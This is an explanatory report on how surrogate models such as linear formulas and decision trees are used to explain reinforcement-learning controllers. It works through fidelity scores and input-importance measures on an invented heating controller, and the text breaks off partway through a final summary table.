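# When a surrogate model fits well enough to show which inputs a controller relies on

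## Controllers, surrogates and the question of fit

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complicated one and use in its place. The practice comes from engineering simulation. A detailed simulation of a factory or a queue can take a lot of time and computing power, so engineers run it at a limited number of settings, fit a formula that is quick to compute to the results, and use the formula from then on. *Tutorial* (Barton, 2020) traces the idea to papers that Robert Blanning published in 1974 and 1975, along with the word "metamodel", still the usual name for a surrogate in that field.

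In machine learning, the complicated model is often a neural network, and the fact that nobody can read it is a bigger problem than its slowness. People use a surrogate, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, to explain the network and draw conclusions about it. Those conclusions depend on how well the two models match, and the match is hardly ever complete.

### What a controller is, and why a learned one is hard to read

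A controller, or policy, is a function that takes the current state of a system, made up of several inputs, and returns an action. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025), the controller of a simulated heat pump has four inputs: the hour of the day, the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lowest comfortable room temperature. It returns one of five power levels. The battery controller in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 21 inputs, including the weather and forecasts of price and demand for the coming hour, and returns a charging or discharging current of up to 60 amperes.

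Both controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, not programmed with handwritten rules. In this method, an algorithm tries actions, computes a numerical reward for each (high for a low electricity bill, for example) and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many numerical parameters. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) mention thousands of parameters even for modest control tasks.

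The owner of a controller could often print every one of its parameters, but that wouldn't necessarily help anyone understand it. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Any ML Model?* that a model's full mathematical expression correctly answers how the model tells its cases apart, but leaves users no wiser because it has too many terms for a person to keep in mind. The owner can always run the controller on a state and observe the output, which is all a surrogate requires.

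There are practical reasons to explain what a controller does. Van Puyvelde and colleagues attribute energy companies' slow uptake of such controllers to opacity. These companies have to answer for what their products do, and their customers may want to know why the heating came on. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) note in *ORCAID* that the European Union's AI Act also requires the instructions for high-risk systems to include information relevant to explaining their output.

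### Making a surrogate

The recipe has four steps and varies little from one paper to the next.

Fitting a surrogate starts with a collection of states. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran their trained game-playing controllers for 1,000 episodes per environment and recorded every state the controllers reached. A running controller passes through some regions, such as those near the starting position, far more often than others, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues group the visited states into clusters, pick cluster centres at random and add a little noise to each, rather than using the recorded states directly.

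The next step is to record the controller's action at every state in the collection. These actions are the targets for the fit, and their quality doesn't matter at this stage, so a faithful surrogate of a bad controller reproduces its bad actions. Renftle and colleagues stress that the surrogate has to predict the complex model's outputs, not the "true" ones.

Then someone chooses a readable kind of model and fits it. A linear model has the form

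g(x) = b0 + b1 x1 + b2 x2 + … + bn xn,

where each coefficient b gives the change in output per unit of one input. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with a fixed output at the end of each branch. Qian and colleagues try both, and logistic regression as well, a relative of the linear model that returns the probability of each action. ORCAID, the method of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, combines the first two: a tree whose questions may weigh several inputs at once, with a separate linear formula at the end of each branch. To keep these formulas short, the method drops an input if its coefficient is very small, or if the error grows by less than a set tolerance without it. So an input can be missing from a surrogate because the controller ignores it, or merely because the extra accuracy was not worth another term to whoever set the tolerance.

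The last step is to score the surrogate on held-out states, which were not used to fit it. Otherwise, a large enough tree could look perfect just by storing the recorded actions. Van Puyvelde and colleagues fit their trees on two months of data and test them on 14 other days.

The score should measure fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the controller's. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report this separately from performance, which is how well either of them does the job. The distinction also matters outside control. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical data, and scored the surrogates against the networks' predictions. Several surrogates with high fidelity did worse on the real data than a linear model fitted directly to that data.

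Simpler surrogates generally match the original less closely, as Renftle and colleagues note, and the user has to decide how much fidelity to give up for simplicity. Van Puyvelde and colleagues built trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions, and the larger trees earned rewards closer to the original controller's. But 31 questions are already a lot to keep in mind, and an explanation short enough to fit on one line will usually be partly wrong.

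### Replacing, predicting, explaining

How much a surrogate's errors matter depends on what the surrogate is used for. Kleijnen and Sargent, in *A Methodology for Fitting and Validating Metamodels in Simulation*, list understanding, prediction, optimisation, and verification and validation as possible goals. For controllers, three uses need to be distinguished.

One use of a surrogate is to replace the controller's network and run the building itself. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) does this for heating and air conditioning. It extracts a decision tree from an opaque controller's decisions, verifies the tree and then uses it as the policy. Resemblance to the network is only a means to good control, so if the tree keeps the rooms comfortable at low cost, occasional departures from the network's decisions hardly matter.

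Another use of a surrogate is to predict what the controller would do in a great many states, with less computation than running the controller itself. The surrogate's outputs have to be close to the controller's, but how it arrives at them doesn't matter.

The third use is to explain the controller by learning from the surrogate which inputs the controller uses, which matter most, and in which direction each one pushes the action. This report covers only this third use. A surrogate can fail at the other two and still be somewhat useful for explanation.

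Butt and colleagues fitted a decision tree to their best battery controller, after sorting its actions into charge, idle and discharge. The tree singles out the battery's state of charge, the battery's power, the current price, the price forecast for the next half hour and the humidity. It earned a profit of 29.34 euros on the test data, compared with the controller's 568.49, and Butt and colleagues say that such trees cannot replace the learned controllers. But the low profit does not show whether the tree has the right inputs, because reducing a continuous range of currents to three classes would reduce profit even if every input were right.

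A surrogate that fits the data more closely can also be worse at explaining how an input affects the output. Barton simulated a simple queue at six average service times, three runs each, and fitted curves to the average wait. A straight line correctly showed that waits get longer as service slows, although it gave an impossible wait of minus 44 time units when extended to a service time of zero. A cubic curve passed closer to the data overall, but it wrongly showed waits getting shorter over one stretch as service slowed. Barton advises that uses of a metamodel beyond its original purpose "are not appropriate".

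### R-squared, worked by hand

The commonest score for a surrogate with numerical outputs is R-squared. Write f for the controller, g for the surrogate and s for a held-out state. Then

R-squared = 1 − (mean of [f(s) − g(s)]²) / (variance of f(s)).

The numerator is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the two outputs. The denominator is the variance of the controller's output, the average squared distance of f(s) from its mean. The ratio is therefore the share of the variation that the surrogate misses, and R-squared is one minus this ratio.

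For example, suppose a heating controller outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilowatts in four held-out states, with a mean of 5. The first two states are mild and the last two are freezing. The surrogate is a decision tree that splits once, on whether it is freezing outside, and returns 3 kilowatts for mild states and 7 for freezing ones.

| State | Controller | Surrogate | Squared error | Squared distance of controller's output from its mean |
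|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

R-squared is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80, which is usually described as the surrogate explaining 80% of the variance. This does not mean the surrogate is right 80% of the time, since it is off by a kilowatt in every state. A different surrogate with outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 6 would also have an R-squared of 0.80, although it would be exactly right in three states and two kilowatts off in the fourth.

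A perfect match gives 1. A surrogate that always returns the controller's mean output gives 0, and a worse one gives a negative number, which can easily happen on held-out states. If the controller's output never changes, the variance is zero and the formula is undefined. One of the controllers that Qian and colleagues trained to play the maze game Ms. Pac-Man behaved this way, taking a single action throughout the recorded games. Where actions are discrete, as in that game, people tend instead to count how often the surrogate and controller agree.

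### A heating controller with four inputs

An invented controller, simple enough to write down in full, makes the difficulty easy to see. It heats a house with a hot-water tank and has four inputs:

- x1, the temperature error, meaning how far the room is below its target
- x2, the outdoor temperature, with the sign turned so that colder weather gives a higher value
- x3, the electricity price
- x4, the level of the tank

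Each input is on a scale where its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so a value of 1 lies one standard deviation above average. The four are independent of one another. (In a real house they would not be; cold weather and high prices tend to arrive together.) The controller's output, also measured from its average, is

f = 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2 + 0.4 x3 x4.

The variances of the three terms are 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16, and they add up to 1.

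Now suppose that the owner has never seen this formula. She follows the recipe, records a few thousand states and outputs, and fits a linear model. Apart from small sampling errors, she will get

g = 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2.

The coefficients of price and tank level are zero. The residual, which is the controller's output minus the surrogate's, is 0.4 x3 x4. Its variance is 0.16, so R-squared is 1 − 0.16/1 = 0.84.

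Most people would consider that a decent fit, and the formula is very easy to read. The controller uses both price and tank level, but the owner would naturally conclude from the formula that it uses neither. A rise of one standard deviation in price raises the output by 0.4 when the tank is one standard deviation above its average level, and lowers it by 0.4 when the tank is one standard deviation below. These effects cancel on average, and a linear model has only one coefficient per input, so the best-fitting coefficient for price is zero. Yet when the tank is two standard deviations above average, price affects the output as strongly as the temperature error does.

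This controller always returns the same output for the same state, so the missing 16% is real behavior that a weighted sum of the inputs cannot express, not noise. The score measures how much of the behavior is missing but doesn't show which inputs are involved. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general limitation that surrogates can reach reasonable fidelity but still explain the approximation, not the original policy. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021), a study of decision trees fitted to game-playing controllers, accordingly examines whether a highly accurate surrogate exists separately from how far it captures the underlying decision making.

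The owner of the heating controller would draw four conclusions from her surrogate: a colder room raises the output, colder weather also raises it, room temperature matters more than the weather, and price and tank level do not matter at all. The first three are true and the fourth is false, although all four come from the same surrogate, with its score of 0.84. Anyone who can see f written out can tell which conclusions are true, but the owner has only the surrogate, its score and the ability to run the controller again. How can she tell which of the four to believe?

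## What the measures of fidelity measure

The owner of the heating controller has one measure of her surrogate's fit, an R-squared of 0.84. If her controller chose from a list of actions, returned probabilities or set several outputs at once, she would have a different kind of score. Each kind can be high even if the surrogate shows little about which inputs the controller relies on. For any of them, it helps to know what a surrogate would score if it used no inputs.

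Researchers have measured fidelity separately from accuracy since at least the mid-1990s, when they were looking for ways to turn trained neural networks into readable rules. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. They scored each tree on accuracy, the percentage of test examples it classified correctly, and fidelity, the percentage on which it chose the same class as the network. On heart disease data, the trees had an accuracy of 81.8% and a fidelity of 94.1%.

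TREPAN also uses fidelity to decide where to grow the tree. For each branch, it multiplies the share of examples that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, then extends the branch with the largest product. A branch that few examples reach can therefore stay crude, even if the tree usually disagrees with the network there.

### Squared error, R-squared and correlation

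The simplest measure for numerical outputs is the mean squared error, which depends on the units. The one-split tree in the earlier example had an error of 1 with outputs in kilowatts, which would become one million in watts. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, who score the fidelity of ORCAID's rules by squared error on test data, warn that raw values from different control tasks can't be compared without adjusting for the range of the actions.

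Even in fixed units, mean squared error is hard to judge without knowing the variance of the controller's output. An error of 0.01 is excellent if the variance is 1, but if the variance is 0.01, a surrogate that always returns the mean output does just as well. The main reason to prefer R-squared is that it divides the error by the variance, so this constant surrogate always scores 0.

Some people report the squared correlation instead, often also calling it R-squared. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a plot of the surrogate's outputs against the controller's follows a straight line. Adding a constant to every surrogate output, or doubling them all, doesn't change r. Suppose the controller returns 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilowatts, as before, and a surrogate returns 11, 12, 13 and 14. The squared correlation is 1, but R-squared is −10.5. A surrogate that returns 8, 6,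 4 and 2 also has a squared correlation of 1, and its R-squared is −3.

The two scores are linked by

R-squared = r² − (sg/sf − r)² − ((mg − mf)/sf)²,

where mf and mg are the mean outputs of controller and surrogate, and sf and sg are their standard deviations. The first subtracted term is the penalty for a wrong spread and the second is the penalty for a constant offset, so R-squared can never exceed the squared correlation. For a linear model with an intercept, fitted by least squares, both penalties vanish on the data used for fitting. On held-out states they usually don't.

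A constant offset is acceptable when the goal is to learn which inputs matter. A surrogate that is always two kilowatts too high may still have every input and every direction right, and a low R-squared alongside a high correlation suggests this kind of error. A reversed surrogate gets every direction wrong, but a squared correlation hides this because squaring removes the minus sign. Checking r before reporting its square would reveal the error.

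A score near zero can mislead too. Eshbaugh trained a network on slightly noisy data from the formula x sin x, with x between −4 and 4. The network learned the curve almost perfectly, but a linear surrogate of it had an R-squared of −0.01. The curve has the same height at x and −x, so the best straight line through it is flat. That line makes the network's only input look irrelevant, just as the linear model in the heating example made the price look irrelevant.

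### Discrete actions

For controllers that choose from a list of actions, the usual score is the agreement rate, the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the controller choose the same action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) uses it as its fidelity score.

A battery controller might stay idle in 900 of 1,000 test states and charge in the other 100, when the price is low. One surrogate always predicts idle. Another uses the price and correctly predicts charging in 80 of the 100 charging states, but also predicts it in 80 states where the controller is idle.

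| Surrogate | Matches in 900 idle states | Matches in 100 charging states | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always idle | 900 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Uses the price | 820 | 80 | 90% | 0.56 |

Both agree with the controller 90% of the time, and only one of them has any input in it. The last column is Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

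The expected agreement is how often the controller and the surrogate would agree if each picked actions at random, with each action as frequent as it is now. For the always-idle surrogate this is 90%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. The surrogate that uses the price is idle in 840 states and charges in 160. Its expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.772, and its kappa is 0.128/0.228, or 0.56.

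Kappa can still be high when a surrogate gets a rare action wrong every time. Suppose a vehicle's controller steers left in 49% of states, steers right in 49%, and brakes in the remaining 2%, which are the states with an obstacle ahead. A surrogate that gets all the steering right but steers left instead of braking has an agreement rate of 98% and a kappa of 0.96, even though it doesn't use the obstacle sensor. Reporting agreement separately for each action would expose the problem, because agreement on braking is zero.

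The always-idle surrogate has real counterparts. For the single-action Ms. Pac-Man controller of Qian and colleagues, the decision tree is a single leaf that tests no inputs, yet it agrees with the controller in all 173,506 recorded states. The same happened in Road Runner, another Atari game, over 278,159 states. Qian and colleagues rightly treat both cases as uninformative. Kappa is undefined in both, because the expected agreement is also 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

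Researchers can also apply a numerical measure to discrete actions by numbering the actions and fitting a formula to the numbers. This makes sense for a heat pump with five power levels, because the levels have a natural order. In a game with 18 actions, the numbers are only labels, so predicting action 9 when the controller takes action 10 is no better than predicting action 2. Qian and colleagues tried linear regression on action numbers in Road Runner, and the resulting surrogates scored essentially nothing in the game.

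### Action probabilities

Many controllers return a probability for each action, and a comparison of the top choices throws most of that away. The usual alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the controller gives action a the probability p(a) in some state and the surrogate gives it q(a), the divergence in that state is

the sum over all actions of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)).

The KL divergence between the controller's and the surrogate's action probabilities is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The score is its average over the test states. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports this average alongside the agreement rate. The paper studies distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is in effect a surrogate that doesn't have to be readable by people.

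A surrogate can score well on agreement and poorly on divergence, or the reverse. If the only options in a state are to charge or stay idle, and the controller charges with probability 0.51 and the surrogate with probability 0.49, their top choices differ but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the controller charges with probability 0.99 and the surrogate with probability 0.51, their top choices agree but the divergence is about 0.62.

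A surrogate that uses no inputs can also have a low divergence. Suppose the controller's probability of charging is 0.55 when the price is low and 0.45 when it is high, and the two prices are equally common. A surrogate that always outputs 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.005, which looks excellent. But if the system carries out the more probable action, as many do after training, the price determines every action, and this surrogate ignores the price. The remedy is to compute the divergence of the best constant surrogate and measure how much of it the real surrogate removes, a comparison already built into R-squared.

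At the other extreme, the divergence is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an action that the controller sometimes takes. It therefore isn't a sensible way to score a decision tree with one fixed action per leaf against a controller that randomises.

### Several outputs and small test sets

A robot's controller may set the torque of several joints at once, so a measure of fidelity has to combine the errors across joints. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues average the squared error over the action's dimensions. Their largest task, a simulated running robot, has six.

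An average of this kind can hide a complete failure on one output. Suppose a controller sets a heater, whose output has a variance of 5, and a fan, whose output has a variance of 0.05. A surrogate matches the heater perfectly but keeps the fan at its mean speed. Pooling the errors and variances gives an R-squared of 1 − 0.05/5.05, or 0.99, while averaging the two outputs' R-squareds gives 0.5. Only the separate figures, 1 and 0, show that the surrogate captures none of the fan's variation. If only the fan responds to humidity, the surrogate also misses the controller's use of humidity.

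Then there is the matter of luck. An agreement rate p measured on n independent states has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true rate will usually lie within two standard errors of the measured one. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data had 303 examples. Their 94.1% therefore comes with a margin of nearly 3 percentage points either way, and the 95.9% that they measured on 435 examples of congressional voting may not be a better result at all. On their largest data set, 20,000 stretches of DNA, the margin is less than half a point. (They tested by cross-validation, with a different tree for each part of the data, so these margins are approximate.)

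A surrogate that matches the controller in all of 100 independent test states could still disagree with it in about 3% of states overall. Recorded states are rarely independent. A room's temperature hardly changes from one minute to the next, so a thousand consecutive minutes provide much less evidence than a thousand independent states.

R-squared has no such simple formula, and a few extreme states can determine its value. In the four-state example, the surrogate that was wrong only in the last state scored 0.80, but it would have scored 1 without that state.

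### Accuracy about the world

All these measures compare a surrogate with a controller, and none shows whether either is right. Eshbaugh's clearest example is a network that predicts medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate matched the network with an R-squared of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67. According to Eshbaugh, the network's advantage lay in parts of its behaviour that the surrogate did not capture.

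The 0.92 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know what the network does, and the 0.67 is discouraging only for someone who wants to know what drives medical costs. Eshbaugh's second example, on California house prices, shows the two quantities varying independently. He trained a network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. Its linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest tenth, but it predicted prices worse than the network did in the middle range and better in the richest tenth.

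Accuracy can also raise fidelity without copying, because two models that are both usually right will usually agree. To control for this, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* trains a second student on an independently trained teacher and measures how well that student matches the first teacher. If it matches about as well as the first teacher's own student does, then the first student's agreement with its teacher comes from general competence.

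Craven and Shavlik's figures allow a rough check of the same kind. On their data about promoters, a type of DNA sequence, the network was right in 90.6% of cases and the tree in 87.6%. With two classes and unrelated mistakes, the two would agree in about 81% of cases, and the measured fidelity was not much higher, at 85.7%. For heart disease, the same calculation gives 72%, but the measured fidelity was 94.1%, so the tree evidently reproduced behavior particular to that network, including its mistakes.

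The owner of the heating controller could run this control if she had a second controller, trained separately for the same house. Any sensible controller heats more when the room is cold, and that alone might let a surrogate of the second controller match her controller with an R-squared of 0.8. Most of her surrogate's 0.84 would then reflect what heating a house requires rather than anything specific to her controller.

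It is unsettled whether higher fidelity tends to go with better performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students trained on small data sets gained more from distillation the more closely they agreed with their teachers, although agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which covers mathematical and commonsense reasoning, found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation. These results may not conflict, because the first paper counts matching top choices and the second measures how similar the written answers are.

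### Reward when the surrogate takes control

The remaining measure is the total reward the surrogate achieves when it controls the system, expressed as a share of the controller's total reward. It does not compare their outputs.

Qian and Zhao report both this and the agreement rate. Their version of SILVER, a method for extracting readable policies, first estimates how much each input contributed to the controller's choice in each recorded state. It then finds states on the boundary between two actions, queries the controller for its action in each, and fits a surrogate to the results. There is only one boundary state for every pair of actions, so the surrogate is fitted to very little data: 36 states for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 of Road Runner.

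For a Ms. Pac-Man controller trained with the algorithm PPO, a logistic regression agreed with the controller in 82.9% of states but played badly. For a Road Runner controller trained with another algorithm, DQN, a decision tree agreed in only 54.7% of states but slightly outscored the controller. Qian and Zhao conclude that fidelity does not measure how well a surrogate performs the task. The comparison is loose, though, because the two cases differ in game, controller and type of surrogate.

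Qian and colleagues make a cleaner comparison in their later study of ReShap, which uses all visited states rather than boundary states. In a simulated moon landing, a decision tree agreed with the DQN controller in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the controller's reward. A logistic regression fitted to the same controller agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the controller's reward. After this result, Qian and colleagues made reward their primary measure and kept fidelity as a secondary diagnostic.

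That ranking suits a surrogate meant to replace the controller, but it should be reversed for one meant to explain it. A surrogate that gets twice the controller's reward must be acting differently, so it is a poor guide to what the DQN controller does, however well it performs.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues scored their surrogates by squared error, share of reward and number of parameters. They compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and with Cubist and RuleFit, two older methods for learning rules. The figures below are averages over nine runs for two of their nine tasks, a one-legged hopping robot and a cart that balances a jointed pole.

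| Task | Surrogate | Mean squared error on test data | Share of controller's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | ORCAID | 0.051 | 89% |
| Hopping robot | Cubist | 0.046 | 86% |
| Hopping robot | Decision tree | 0.056 | 17% |
| Hopping robot | RuleFit | 0.077 | 85% |
| Jointed pole | ORCAID | 0.012 | 103% |
| Jointed pole | Cubist | 0.012 | 69% |
| Jointed pole | Decision tree | 0.042 | 5% |
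| Jointed pole | RuleFit | 0.043 | 7% |

On the hopping robot, the decision tree matched the controller more closely than RuleFit did but earned a fifth of RuleFit's reward. On the jointed pole, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error but earned quite different rewards. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small deviations add up. A slightly wrong push leads to a slightly different state, where the next push is wrong too, and the surrogate soon reaches states that the controller never reaches. A surrogate that relies on the right inputs can therefore still earn a low reward.

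Studies of this kind often also test readability, which is easy to confuse with fidelity. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate sets of rules on 15 questions about how understandable they were. The language models received the rules and a description of the task, but not the controller. A clear surrogate could have scored very well on either test even if it was completely wrong about the controller.

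Reward can also enter earlier, while someone is fitting the surrogate. VIPER, the method introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), extracts decision trees from controllers and concentrates on states where a mistake would be expensive. An older method, DAGGER, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes, uses only the controller's chosen action. VIPER also uses Q-values, which estimate the total future reward that would follow from each possible action in a state. As *MAVIPER* (2022) sets out, the weight of a state is

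weight = V − (lowest Q-value of any action),

where V is the future reward expected if the controller carries on as usual. VIPER then draws its training states in proportion to these weights. If the controller can expect a reward of 10, and the worst available action would bring that down to 0, the state has a weight of 10. Where the worst action still leaves 9.5, the weight is 0.5, and VIPER draws the state a twentieth as often.

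The weight depends only on the worst action. A state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0 gets a weight of 10, although a tree that confuses the best two actions would lose only 0.1. For controllers without Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then depends on how improbable the least likely action is, which may have little to do with the reward at stake.

A tree fitted in this way favours the inputs that prevent serious mistakes, which may not be the ones that most often change the action. If the battery controller responded to the price every hour to gain a few cents, and to the battery's temperature twice a year to prevent a fire, a short VIPER tree might well split on temperature and leave out the price. Its agreement rate over an ordinary week would be poor, even though the controller does use the one input it shows.

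## What it means for a controller to depend on an input

A battery controller that responds to the price every hour, and to the battery's temperature twice a year, relies on both inputs. Which it relies on more depends on the definition of "relies on", and several are in use. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a data scientist who trains a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on 731 days of bike rentals. She ranks its 12 inputs by two common measures of importance. Temperature, season and humidity are in the top six of both rankings, but in a different order. Both rankings are correct, because the two measures define importance differently.

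The heating controller is simple enough to work out every definition by hand. Its output is

f = 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2 + 0.4 x3 x4,

where x1 is the temperature error, x2 the cold outside, x3 the price and x4 the tank level. The inputs are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the output also has a variance of 1.

### Any change at all

In the weakest sense, a controller depends on an input if changing only that input changes the output in at least one state. All four inputs meet this definition. But when the tank is at exactly its average level, changing the price doesn't change the output, so seeing no change in a single test proves very little.

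This definition doesn't take into account how often the input affects the output, or by how much. Suppose the controller also had a fault alarm that is on in one state out of 10,000 and subtracts 5 from the output. Responding to the alarm would be the most drastic thing the controller does, but the alarm would account for about a quarter of one percent of the output's variance.

### Shares of the variance

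The total-effect index, T, measures how much an input matters across all states. Fix every other input, let this one vary over its usual range, and take the variance of the output. Then average over the possible values of the other inputs and divide by the output's total variance:

T = (mean variance of f when every input except one is known) / (variance of f).

*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) describes T as the proportion of the variance "remaining" once the other inputs are known. If the price is the one unknown input, only the term 0.4 x3 x4 can still vary. At a given tank level, its variance is 0.16 x4², and the mean of x4² is 1, so T is 0.16 for the price. The same argument gives 0.16 for the tank level. T is 0.64 for the temperature error and 0.20 for the cold outside.

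The first-order index, S, starts from the opposite end. Fix the one input, average the output over all the others, and see how much this average varies as the input changes:

S = (variance of the mean of f when only one input is known) / (variance of f).

*Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) gives both definitions. The temperature error and the cold outside again get 0.64 and 0.20. Price and tank level get 0 because their effects cancel on average.

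Ewald and colleagues give a starker example with two fair coins. The output is 1 if exactly one coin shows heads, and 0 otherwise. One coin alone doesn't help predict the output, but the two together determine it. Each coin has an S of 0 and a T of 1.

The total-effect indices add up to 1.16 for the heating controller and to 2 for the two coins. In the controller, the product of price and tank level contributes 0.16 of the variance. All of that disappears if either input stops varying, so it counts in full toward both indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) gives this repeated counting of interactions as the reason total indices need not add up to 1. An interaction among three inputs would be counted three times.

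The first-order indices exclude interactions and add up to 0.84. This is also the R-squared of the owner's linear surrogate, which captures only what each input does by itself. The difference between an input's T and its S therefore indicates interaction, as *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out for a product of two independent inputs.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a cruder measure that gives almost the same information as T. It is the increase in error when the controller runs again on the recorded states, with the values of one input shuffled among them and the other inputs unchanged.

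Statisticians usually measure that error against real outcomes, but the owner of a controller can measure it against the controller's original outputs. The error before shuffling is then zero, and the importance is the mean squared change in the output. Shuffling the temperature error changes the output by 0.8 times the difference between two independent draws of x1. That difference has a variance of 2, so the importance is 0.64 × 2, or 1.28. The importance of the cold outside is 0.40, and that of price and tank level is 0.32 each.

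These figures are exactly twice the total-effect indices. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove the relation for any model that predicts its target perfectly, which a controller trivially does when the target is its own output. They also cite a proof that the index computed by free shuffling is zero only if the model does not depend on the input. (States that never occur don't count towards it.)

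The factor of 2 often causes confusion. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) compares three versions of permutation importance used in popular software. With independent inputs, two of them approach twice the variance times T. The third approaches the variance times T, because it averages the forest's predictions over many shuffles before squaring the error. An input could therefore score 0.32 in one package and 0.16 in another, but the ranking of the inputs would be the same.

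Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer to divide the model's error after the shuffle by its error before. A ratio of 2 means the error doubled, and a ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the input. The owner can compute this ratio for her surrogate, with the controller's outputs as the target. The surrogate's error is 0.16, and it rises to 1.44 when she shuffles the temperature error and to 0.56 when she shuffles the cold outside, for ratios of 9 and 3.5. Shuffling the price or the tank level leaves the error at 0.16, for a ratio of 1. That ratio is correct for the surrogate, which has no price in it, but it doesn't show whether the controller relies on the price.

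### Local slope

The measures so far don't show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. For that, the owner needs the local slope, or partial derivative, which is the change in output per unit of one input for a very small change from a particular state, with the other inputs fixed. In every state, the slope is 0.8 for the temperature error and 0.447 for the cold outside. For the price it is 0.4 x4, which is positive when the tank is fuller than average and negative when it is emptier.

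*Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) notes that a partial derivative depends on the point where it is evaluated, so people average it over the states. For the price, positive and negative slopes cancel, and the average is zero. Averaging the squared slopes avoids this and gives 0.64, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.16.

Those are the total-effect indices again, but only because this controller's output follows a straight line whenever a single input varies. For curved functions there is a looser link. Suppose each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the output has variance V, and the slope for one input always has a size between c and C. Then, according to a theorem in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014),

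c²/(12V) ≤ T ≤ C²/(12V).

The 12 appears because such an input has a variance of 1/12. If V is 1 and the slope stays between 1 and 2, then T lies between 0.08 and 0.33.

Slopes are of little use when the actions are discrete. A heat pump with five power levels stays at one level over a range of temperatures and then jumps to the next, so the slope of power against temperature is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A zero slope would wrongly suggest that temperature is irrelevant. We can instead change the temperature input by a realistic amount, say two degrees, and see whether the level goes up or down.

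### Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. For a controller, the inputs are the members, and each input's share is the amount it contributes when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

If the earnings are the variance that a set of inputs can explain, the results are called Shapley effects. Adding the price before the tank level explains no extra variance, and adding it after explains an extra 0.16. Each happens in half of the orders, so the price gets 0.08, and so does the tank level. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the general rule for independent inputs, which splits the variance of each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Each Shapley effect therefore lies between S and T, and the effects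 add up to the whole variance.

The same procedure can split the output in a single state among the inputs. If the price is 2 and the other three inputs are 1, the output is 2.047. It assigns 0.8 to the temperature error, 0.447 to the cold outside, and 0.4 each to price and tank level.

Such an attribution compares the current state with an average one, so its sign can differ from that of the slope, which gives the effect of increasing the input. Suppose the price is one standard deviation below average and the tank one above. Their product lowers the output by 0.4, and the price's attribution is −0.2, but a higher price would raise the output in this state.

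For the heating controller, the definitions give:

| Measure | Temperature error | Cold outside | Price | Tank level | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in output | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Total-effect index | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| First-order index | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
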